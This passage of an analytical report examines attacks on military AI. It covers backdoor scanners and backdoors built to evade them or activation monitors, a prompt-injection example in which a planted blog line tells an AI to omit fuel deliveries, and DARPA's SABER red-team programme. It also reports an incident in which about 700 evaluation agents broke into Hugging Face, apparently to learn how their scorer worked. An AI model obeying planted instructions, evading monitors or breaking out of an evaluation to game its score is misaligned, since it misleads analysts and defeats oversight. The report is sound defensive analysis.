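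The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model as an online service cannot use it. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, not on models like the drone's detector. It also works best when a fixed string triggers a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with a fictional series, then drew 512 samples from the model to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one sample was related to the subject. Methods that read a model's internal signals have similar trouble. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several of them recognised a simple trigger very reliably but did less well on one that depended on context.

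An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also design the backdoor to avoid it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger from the weights of small language models without running them. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors but for none of the 16 where the attacker had adapted to the method. In the eight models where the attacker covered the traces with noise, the backdoor still fired every time. An intelligence service would presumably run every public scanner on its poisoned model before releasing it. A clean scan therefore does more to rule out backdoors from careless attackers than from the ones an army worries about most.

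It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates than to find its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites laboratory work in which simple monitors of a model's internal signals detected active backdoors almost perfectly, but warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known monitor. Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's actions. Their agent has to run a particular command whatever the trigger is, and software can hold risky commands until a person approves them.

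### Prompt injection in an intelligence summary

Prompt injection requires no access to training data or model files. Suppose an analyst asks a language model for a daily summary of 60 open-source reports about a port. The software collects the reports and combines them with the analyst's request into one long text for the model. One report, from a shipping blog that the enemy controls, contains an instruction for any AI system reading the page to describe the traffic as routine and leave out fuel deliveries.

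The model has learned to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably distinguish the analyst's instructions from the blogger's. If it follows the planted sentence, the analyst receives a fluent summary that omits the fuel deliveries, including those described in the other 59 reports.

An injected instruction is worse than the false reports enemies have always planted. Analysts know how to weigh a doubtful source against the others, but an injected instruction can change how the model treats all the sources. If the model then omits something from its summary, the analyst could find the omission only by reading the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Holding risky commands for approval does not help, because a misleading summary looks like any other output.

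A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts. If one planted page had a 1% chance of changing a summary, a hundred pages would have about a 63% chance of changing at least one summary, assuming the attempts were independent. The enemy can also test attacks beforehand on the public version of a commercial model.

Hu and colleagues measured a related attack. To test the rare-string trigger, they hid the string in a ticket excerpt, a chat message or similar text attached to a harmless task. The 10.5% success rate comes from this test, which allowed 32 tries at each task. Agents without the backdoor never produced the attacker's command, so the string had no effect by itself. The figure measures injection combined with poisoning, in a model far smaller than today's leading commercial ones. It cannot be used to estimate how often a plain sentence on a blog would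 steer the models on GenAI.mil.

Defences that stop a fixed list of known injections generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. For the port summary, a test with last year's injected sentences would mostly show whether the model resists attacks that are already known.

### Copying models and recovering training data

Model extraction means copying a model by querying it. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Pleasants, a captain in the US Army Reserve, argues that surprisingly few queries are enough to copy many types of model, and that an attacker can spread them out to stay under the provider's limits. He presents no new experiments. His claim is more plausible for copying a detector that recognizes five types of vehicle than for fully copying a large language model.

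Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in the training data. Smith and Ingram explain that a model is often more confident about examples it was trained on. An army could submit a photograph of its own new vehicle to a captured drone's detector and use the detector's confidence to estimate whether the enemy already had that photograph.

Language models can also repeat passages from their training data. Microsoft's scanner uses this to find triggers, and an attacker could use it to extract sensitive documents. That risk matters more if the Pentagon carries out its plan to train models on classified data.

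Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a tool to measure this risk before a military model enters service. The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the work. The tool attacks an image classifier by generating pictures that produce a strong response for each of its classes. A vision-language model then captions each picture.

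The tool turns the results into four percentages and averages them. An average below 55 counts as low risk and one above 65 as high. The researchers first applied it to three common classifier designs, using a public set of everyday images in ten classes. The tool rated VGG16 high risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. The researchers then trained a VGG16 classifier on pictures of five broad types of military vehicle, such as tanks and self-propelled artillery.

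| Measure | What it counts | Standard tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Generated pictures that a separately trained classifier assigns to the right class | 100.00 | 97.00 |
| Feature | Captions that point to the right class | 14.64 | 27.66 |
| Label | Generated pictures that the image-and-text model labels correctly | 25.84 | 33.18 |
| Model stealing | Original training images that the attacker's copy classifies correctly | 23.28 | 26.33 |
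| Average | | 40.94 | 46.04 |

For the last column, the researchers tuned the attack tools on the classifier's own training data. A real attacker would not have this data, so the column is close to a worst case. Both averages still fall in the low band.

The averages are hard to interpret, however. Random guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, and with standard tools three of the four measures are close to that. The perfect score for quality contributes 25 of the 41 points in the standard-tools average. Shumaker and colleagues explain that the attack keeps only pictures that the target classifier already assigns to the intended class, and concede that this measure does not capture what the pictures look like. Without the quality measure, the average would be about 21 with standard tools and 29 with tuned ones.

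The low scores may also reflect a weak classifier. It was right about 70% of the time on test images, compared with 95% for a VGG16 classifier trained on the everyday images, and the researchers attribute the lower leakage to this lower accuracy. A military model accurate enough to field might leak more.

Learning that the drone can tell a T-72 from a T-90, or that its training images came from a particular valley, would help an enemy more than a blurred picture of a tank, which would reveal little. Shumaker and colleagues grouped all tanks together because they did not expect the captioning model to tell the variants apart, so their scores do not cover leaks of that kind.

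## Field exercises and red-team tests of working systems

A field exercise can show whether an attack stops a system from doing its job, which laboratory tests usually don't show. The attackers face the whole system outdoors, including its sensors, its software and the person supervising it. If a patch on a truck lowers the scores of the example drone's detector but the drone still finds the truck and reports it, the attack has failed. Armed forces hold many exercises that include AI, but they seldom report attacks on the AI and even more rarely give figures.

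### What DARPA found missing

DARPA's earlier programme in this area, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), worked mainly on defences. NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue* reports that GARD researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google and elsewhere built a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for evaluating and defending models, a dataset for studying printed patches, and a collection of sample defences for researchers to practise on. The Pentagon's AI office received some of these tools. The example drone's manufacturer could use them to test its detector on a desktop computer, but not to learn whether a fooled detector ruins a flight.

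Early in 2025, DARPA described the remaining gap in different terms. A notice reprinted in SAM Daily (2025) states that there is "no known reported ecosystem" for assessing deployed military AI under operational conditions. In March, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reported the view of Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, that no well-developed capability for this existed. The slides he showed bidders claim that operational red-teaming of AI "does not exist", while DARPA's programme page refers to "a limited ability".

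The strongest of these claims is hard to reconcile with a trial held in South Australia in late 2023. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes how American and British robotic ground vehicles were used to practise missions linked to long-range strikes while Australian scientists simulated electronic warfare, electro-optical, and navigation and timing attacks on them. A Pentagon official, Kimberly Sablon, called this "rigorous red teaming". Cooper gives no figures for runs, attacks or failures, and does not mention patches or poisoned data.

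DARPA's milder wording therefore fits the evidence better. Some teams could already attack AI vehicles in the field, but they had no common method. According to Bastian's slides, the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, tested tactics, a range for combining physical and digital attacks, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

### How SABER tests a vehicle and a drone

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques can assess AI systems on the battlefield more effectively than a team without them. These techniques fall into four groups: physical objects such as patches, attacks computed against a model, cyber intrusion, and electronic warfare. According to Bastian's slides, no earlier work had combined all four. He told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had been "overly focused on the model".

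Three groups take part. Companies develop the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single kit. The blue teams provide AI systems they already have and help run the experiments. A government team, which may include national laboratories and military operators, designs the exercises, uses the tools to attack the systems, and evaluates the results of its own attacks.

The programme lasts 24 months, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises, and two months to write up the methods. The table combines details from the slides and Bastian's solicitation.

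| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Blue team's aim | Drive itself across terrain to a goal as fast as possible | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed | Reduce the share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser ranging, radar | Colour and thermal cameras |
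| Where attacks can be placed | Along predictable paths | On any side of the aircraft |

Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and each experiment lasts at least a week. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The companies' new tools come into use from the second onwards.

Taking over the steering is out of scope, so the red team has to disrupt the software that locates the vehicle, classifies the ground ahead and detects obstacles. If an attack makes this software mistake long grass for a boulder, the planning software looks for a detour or slows the vehicle down, and testers can use the loss of speed to measure how much the mistake mattered.

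Bastian's solicitation rules out giving the red team passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. DARPA later told bidders that it would vary how much information the team received. A comparison of the team's attacks at each level of information could be one of the programme's most useful results. If the team slowed the vehicle just as much without the model's weights as with them, better protection of the model file would do little to stop that attack.

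The experiments are a weaker test of the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis is about how teams with the new techniques compare with teams without them, but the published plan compares the red team with its own baseline. By month 9 the team will also know the vehicle much better than it did in month 1, so some of its improvement would have come without new tools. Defence is outside SABER's scope, yet DARPA says the blue team will receive feedback. If the blue team fixes a weakness between experiments, the red team's results could get worse even though its methods have improved.

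The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, DARPA's programme for autonomous off-road driving. One bidder's question assumed this, and DARPA's answer did not correct it. Daigle (2026) explains in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER produced software and datasets that can make any ground vehicle with suitable sensors autonomous. A weakness in that software could therefore affect many kinds of vehicle.

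RACER is already moving towards deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox in which four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies and a human approved each engagement. The testers considered the vehicles ready to deploy and planned further tests with serving soldiers. The article mentions no attack on the vehicles' perception.

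### Contracts, but no published results

DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

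These three contracts total about $12.6 million, less than a thousandth of the $13.4 billion AI and autonomy line in the 2026 defence budget. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* estimates that Lockheed Martin's contract pays for about 11 full-time staff. DARPA reimburses BAE's costs under Bastian's programme instead of paying a fixed price because, according to the award notice, there was little or no historical data from which to estimate the work.

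If February 2026 was the first month of the programme, the ground vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and should run until February 2027, and the drone exercise should end in November 2027. On that schedule the baseline experiment is over, but DARPA appears to have published no results, so the public evidence from SABER consists of its plans.

### Scoring an attack

DARPA measures the effectiveness of its red team with a formula:

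R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack (N) divided by its performance without one (B), written as P = N/B on Bastian's slides. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC sum to 1 and determine how much each factor counts.

Suppose an attack slows the ground vehicle from 10 to 4 kilometres an hour, so that P is 0.4. Let T be 0.5 and C be 0.3, with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. The sum is 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.4, so R is 2.5. An attack that does more damage, or takes less time or money, makes the sum smaller and R larger.

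DARPA wants R to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. If the baseline were 2.5, the last target would be 3.5. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle to about 1.7 kilometres an hour, or by leaving the speed at 4 kilometres an hour and cutting both time and cost by 57%. A higher R can therefore mean that an attack was more damaging or that it was cheaper and faster.

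Doing nothing can also earn points under the formula. With the same weights, an attack that has no effect but takes no time or money scores 2, the same as one that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money. A useful report would give P, T and C separately, especially as DARPA may change the weights between the two exercises.

Bastian's slides describe 1/R as "a proxy measure for operational security risk", which appears to be backwards. In the example above, 1/R is 0.4. If the red team improves its attack and slows the vehicle to 2 kilometres an hour, 1/R falls to 0.3 even though the risk has risen. R would be a better proxy for risk, while 1/R roughly measures how well the vehicle withstands the attacks the team tried.

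The drone's score has a different problem, because the slides define N as performance under attack but then use the drone's mission failure rate, which rises as performance falls. The solicitation, published the same day, puts the attacked system's performance in the numerator and states that P lies between 0 and 1. For the drone, that means comparing success rates. The table compares the two calculations for a drone that completes 80% of its missions when not under attack, with the same time, cost and weights as before.

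| Effect of the attack | Missions completed | P on the slides | R on the slides | P in the solicitation | R in the solicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Severe | 20% | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 3.1 |

Under the slides' definition, the useless attack gets the best score. If the failure rate rose to 90%, P would be 1.125, outside the permitted range. This looks like a mistake in the slides, and the solicitation's definition avoids it. Anyone who reads a published value of R for the drone will need to know which definition DARPA used.

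Even with the right definition, a small number of flights could give a misleading result. Suppose a week allows ten flights without the attack and ten with it, and eight succeed without it but only four with it. If the attack had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the attacker's favour about one time in twelve. One more failure under attack would raise R from 2.2 to 2.6, a 16% increase, which is enough for the red team to pass its 10% target.

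Average speed and mission success also do not measure some kinds of harm. If an attack sent the ground vehicle down the wrong valley at full speed, P would stay at 1. DARPA also wants to assess the human supervisor's decisions, but they affect the formula only if they change the vehicle's speed or the drone's success rate.

### Exercises in which nobody attacks the AI

The best-publicised exercises with military AI test things other than resistance to attack. During African Lion 2026, an American-led exercise in Morocco, staff in an operations centre used Maven and queried its data through the language model Claude. An American officer told CBS News (2026) that his team had made one decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. This is one officer's estimate of speed in one drill. CBS News does not report any attempt to feed Maven false data or say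 how many of its suggestions were right.

In the US Army's Operation Jailbreak, companies broke into each other's networks to make drones, sensors and weapons from different makers exchange data, rather than to test their security, as the name might suggest. Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026) reports that 600 people and 50 companies took part in the first event, in Colorado in May, and that 70 companies brought more than 150 pieces of technology to the second, in Florida. Within 30 days of the first event, the Army began giving the new connections to troops in the Middle East command's area.

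The exercise showed that the machines could share data, which helps units find and hit targets faster. Sharing data also enlarged the attack surface, since each new connection may let an intruder in one maker's drone reach another maker's weapon. A red team could measure that risk in a follow-up exercise by starting from one compromised drone and trying to reach the others.

### Language models and the official testers

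SABER does not cover the language models that most Pentagon staff use. The Pentagon's AI office has tried crowdsourcing the search for faults in these models. In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a pilot run by Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on two medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

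That is about four findings per person, though several people may have reported the same fault. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of prompts they tried. Clinicians are well placed to notice a dangerous error in a summary that a security expert would find plausible. They are less likely to think like an enemy planning a prompt injection, so a pilot of this kind provides little evidence of how well GenAI.mil would resist one.

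The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major American weapons under realistic conditions. DARPA names it among the intended users of SABER's methods, but the office appears to have published little about attacks on AI. The best-known findings from Pentagon security tests, which GAO summarised in 2018, concern conventional computing.

The office may also have less money for such work. The Department of War's budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2027, compared with $336.1 million in 2026. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, which may explain part of the fall, and some of the work may have moved to other budget lines.

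### How far an exercise result reaches

DARPA chose two systems, a ground vehicle and a drone, because they differ in viewpoint, movement and sensors. It hopes that tactics that work on both will also work on new systems. The choice is reasonable, but two systems are a small sample, and an attack that fools both might still fail against a ship's radar. DARPA also told bidders to assume that the machines operate independently, so the exercises may show little about swarms.

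SABER will also not directly fill the gap that DARPA identified, which concerned deployed systems. According to the programme page, the red team will assess systems that could be deployed within one to three years. Testing before deployment gives the owner time to fix a weakness, but it does not show how well the drones and targeting software already in service would resist the same attacks.

The owners of the tested systems agreed to take part. Owners who expect bad results may be less willing to volunteer, so the systems that most need testing may go untested. The Pentagon could solve this for equipment it owns by ordering tests, but the red team would still need the supplier's help to examine the training data and the retraining process.

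A red team also has less time and freedom than a real enemy. It cannot spend three years getting an agent hired at the example drone's labelling subcontractor. A successful attack shows that the attack is possible under the conditions of the exercise, but a failed one may mean either that the drone is secure or that the team needed another month. A failed attack is therefore worth reporting only with a record of what the team tried and for how long.

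Outsiders may never see such a record, because SABER's participants need a secret clearance to attend the exercises and DARPA must approve anything they publish. These restrictions make sense because a detailed account of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it, but they can also keep the account from other manufacturers whose vehicles have the same weakness. DARPA could publish the number of runs and the average loss of speed without describing the attack, which would at least let outsiders judge whether the laboratory results exaggerate the danger.

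## Incidents in service and the dispute over supplier access

Reports from a war can reveal attacks that no exercise has tried. They are harder to interpret than exercise results, because journalists and foreign analysts rarely have the recordings and software versions that exercise organisers would keep. A failure is evidence of an attack on AI only if the enemy caused it and a trained model was the part that failed. Public reports from the war in Ukraine often establish that the enemy caused a failure, but hardly ever that a trained model was the part that failed.

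### Deception and jamming in Ukraine

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that Russian drone crews had mistaken them for real ones. A Ukrainian official told the newspaper that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks, though that figure comes from the side that built them. The decoys apparently fooled people watching video, and nothing in the report suggests that software chose the targets. The incident is therefore not evidence that decoys can fool an automated detector, although good copies might well do so because they look like real launchers.

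Putting car tyres on aircraft comes closer to an evasion attack. In September 2023, CNN published satellite images of Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings, and a NATO official suggested that Russia wanted to protect them from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone, an American defence news site. Her remark suggests that someone had tested a model on such images. It doesn't show that Russia intended to fool a particular model, or that any weapon missed a bomber because of the tyres.

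In June 2025, Ukraine's security service released footage of its drones striking Russian bombers, some of which had tyres on their wings. The service said human operators controlled the drones, with software taking over on some when the signal failed. The strikes are therefore a poor test of whether tyres fool software.

Interference with satellite navigation has done damage that is easier to measure. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, to below 10%. Ukraine feeds false positions to Russian Shahed attack drones. These cases show that electronic warfare works against conventional guidance, since an Excalibur shell contains no trained model and the basic Shahed doesn't need one to fly to fixed coordinates.

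They still matter for AI because both sides have responded by fitting drones with cameras and software that can follow the terrain or hold a target without a signal. These drones depend less on the radio spectrum and more on their models, which gives the enemy a stronger reason to attack the models.

Captured drones could help an opponent design camouflage against their detectors. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets with AI. The published parts included a processor module from the American company Nvidia. An engineer who could read the model from the drone's storage would have the white-box access that many laboratory attacks assume. But the parts list doesn't show that anyone copied the model, and neither side appears to have said publicly that it used a captured detector to design camouflage.

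### Compromised packages and a breached model library

Attackers have already compromised shared AI software. Ultralytics publishes several of the YOLO detectors, including the small version on which Wang and colleagues tried their patch. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into the company's Python package, which programmers install to train and run these detectors. According to an analysis by the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site that distributes the package, the attackers tampered with the automated process that builds each release, so the malicious code never appeared in the public source code. They later published more releases using an access token that the maintainers had not revoked.

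The code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, which owners tend to notice. A more patient attacker with the same access could have altered training runs or copied images from the example drone's manufacturer. A review of the public source code would have found nothing, and a fingerprint check would have passed, because the infected package was the official release. A bill of materials could have shown the manufacturer which computers had installed the package, but only afterwards.

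In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a gateway library for language models. The code stole passwords and access keys. The stolen keys could matter more to a military developer than the infected computer, because an intruder could use them later to reach a data store or build server.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. No foreign power was behind the breach, but it shows that an intruder can get into a site from which the drone's manufacturer might download its base model. It does not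 show whether such an intruder could also replace a popular model without anyone noticing.

No armed force appears to have reported an infected system from any of these three incidents. Military developers also use public packages and models, so the lack of reports could mean they were lucky, kept approved copies of older versions, or dealt with the problem privately.

### Who can change a deployed model

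The most detailed public evidence about a supplier's access to a language model on military networks comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to an AFP story in Dawn, the Pentagon typically reserves that label for organisations from adversary countries.

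Later that month, the government argued in a filing to a federal court in California that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during an operation if the company felt that the military was crossing its "red lines". If this were right, Anthropic would have a permanent way into the system, and so would anyone who hacked the company.

Anthropic had also brought a parallel case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the court asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. Two weeks later the company replied that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on classified Pentagon networks, AP (2026) reported.

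By August, the government no longer disputed this. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California states that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to its deployed technology. The table summarises the division of control that Judge Rita Lin described.

| Stage | What Anthropic can do | What the Pentagon can do |
|---|---|---|
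| Training | Decide what the model learns, including what it refuses | Give feedback and request changes |
| Testing before use | Respond to feedback, but not run or supervise the tests | Test the model alongside cloud providers, then approve or reject it |
| Use | Neither see prompts nor alter the model nor shut it down | Run the model; Anthropic can limit its use only by contract |
| Replacement | Train a new model | Test the new model before approving it |

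To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one, because Claude cannot take small updates as ordinary software does. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Most of these details come from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not rebut them, and it relied on his description of the tests in its own argument. But an employee's statement, even if uncontested, is weaker evidence than an independent inspection. The declaration also covers only Anthropic's access. The contractors and cloud providers that install and run Claude may have more access, and anyone who can write to their servers could in principle replace the model.

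Lin also traced how the government's argument changed. On 17 March 2026, Emil Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk in updates. In the final round of arguments, the government described the threat as "model poisoning" and said real-time access was not its true concern.

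A poisoned replacement is technically more plausible than a remote switch, because Anthropic controls the training of each new model and the Pentagon has to judge the result mostly by its behaviour. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why pre-deployment tests would miss hidden biases. One possible reason is that the testers compare the model's responses to realistic prompts with a baseline, which would not reveal a backdoor unless one of those prompts contained its trigger.

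The same weakness applies to every supplier of such models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many defence IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. Even at an honest supplier, a recruited employee or an intruder could tamper with a model without the company's knowledge.

Michael's memo of 2 March also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it does not change in this way. Its answers can still become less useful as the enemy adopts new equipment and tactics, and the Pentagon eventually has to choose between keeping an ageing model and repeating its tests on a new one.

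Other countries have to ask the same question about software they buy from American firms. Poland has been promised control of the keys and servers for Maven, but that does not settle who updates the software. Banner and Backbone points out that it also leaves open how much of the code and models Poland can audit.

### Two laws and two rulings

The judges had to decide whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ruled differently, partly because Hegseth had used two laws with different definitions. Who controls updates is a separate question for engineers.

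In the California case, the relevant law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, introduce unwanted functions into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a rule against covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. On 27 August 2026 she ruled that the designation was unlawful and arbitrary, that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, and that it had denied the company due process. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work, although the law requires such an explanation. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, even though the rules assigned the assessment to another official. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

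The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage by "any person" and the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September 2026, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

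The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

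The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. Before delivery, Anthropic can shape what Claude refuses to do, which worried the majority in Washington. Its lack of access to the model after delivery undermined the government's first argument in California.

The government's case is strongest on reliability. A commander has to know what a system will do, and an unexpected refusal during an air attack would do the same harm whether an enemy or a well-meaning engineer caused it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also depends on Anthropic for new models, so it cannot rely indefinitely on the version it has tested.

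Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, which gave the majority in Washington some evidence of refusals. It is less clear how far that evidence applies to military systems. The one refusal Lin discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version. She found no sign that the agency blamed Anthropic or disliked how the company fixed the problem.

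Anthropic's best argument is that it concealed nothing. It told the Pentagon which uses it considered unsafe and why, and repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and objects only to the Pentagon's use of a law against sabotage when ordinary purchasing rules would have sufficed. The dispute also matters to assessors because if a supplier risks exclusion for stating what its model will not do reliably, the next supplier may say less, and testers would then have to find those limits themselves.

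Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

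Neither ruling found that Anthropic had sabotaged a military system. The litigation is evidence about what a supplier could do and should not be counted as an attack.

### Why the absence of reports proves little

None of the public cases above shows an enemy defeating a fielded military model through a weakness in the model itself. The public record would look much the same whether such attacks were rare or fairly common. They may be rare, since cheap nets, jammers and decoys already work.

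Both sides have reasons to keep a successful attack secret. An army that finds a pattern that hides its trucks from enemy drones will not announce it, because the enemy would retrain its detector. The enemy will not announce that its drones keep missing trucks either. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that such an attack has happened, and that a successful one would have a 5% chance of becoming public. If no report appears, the probability that it has happened falls only to about 49%.

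Reporting rules do little to change this. American defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, but the public does not normally see those reports. The standard contract clause defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks, so it would cover an intrusion into the example drone's build server but not a printed pattern stuck on a truck. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such a law would help outsiders only if some version of the reports became public.

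Many attacks would also look like accidents. RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. If fooled detectors caused 1% of those losses, there would be 100 such attacks a month among thousands of losses to jamming, flat batteries and crashes. An attack that makes a detector miss a truck is even harder to count, because the drone returns undamaged and its crew may never learn that the truck was there.

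A crew that learned the drone had missed a truck would still need more than the drone's report to identify the cause. If the drone had stored its video, engineers could edit the suspicious pattern out of the footage and run the same version of the detector on it again. If the detector then found the truck, they would know the pattern had contributed to the miss. To establish that the enemy had designed the pattern to defeat the detector, they would also have to compare its effect with that of an ordinary tarpaulin of the same size. But many attack drones destroy their video on impact, and no other copy exists.

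## Reliability engineering: how much assurance testing can give

Incidents seldom leave enough evidence to count failures, so an army that wants to know how often its drones will miss a truck has to run trials. Reliability engineers have well-established methods for estimating a failure rate from trial results. They developed these methods for machinery and conventional software, and the methods suit accidental failures much better than failures caused by an attacker.

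### Reliability depends on how a unit uses the system

Reliability is the probability that a system works as required under a stated operational profile, which is the range of conditions and inputs the system meets in use, with how often each occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a paper with two co-authors from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, define a classifier's failure probability as

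λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

x is an input, such as an image. I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x being the next input. The formula adds up the chances of all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The table applies the formula to the example drone, with fictional figures.

| Scene | Trucks missed | Share of summer flights | Share of winter flights |
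|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1% | 70% | 30% |
| Edge of a wood | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Fog | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| All scenes | | 3.7% missed | 11.3% missed |

The detector is the same in both seasons, but it misses three times as many trucks in winter. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a profile, just as a security claim is incomplete without a threat model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The profile can also change without anyone noticing. The National Academies point out that dirt on a sensor, or an update to the sensor's software, can shift the data that reaches the model.

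### What 3,000 clean trials show

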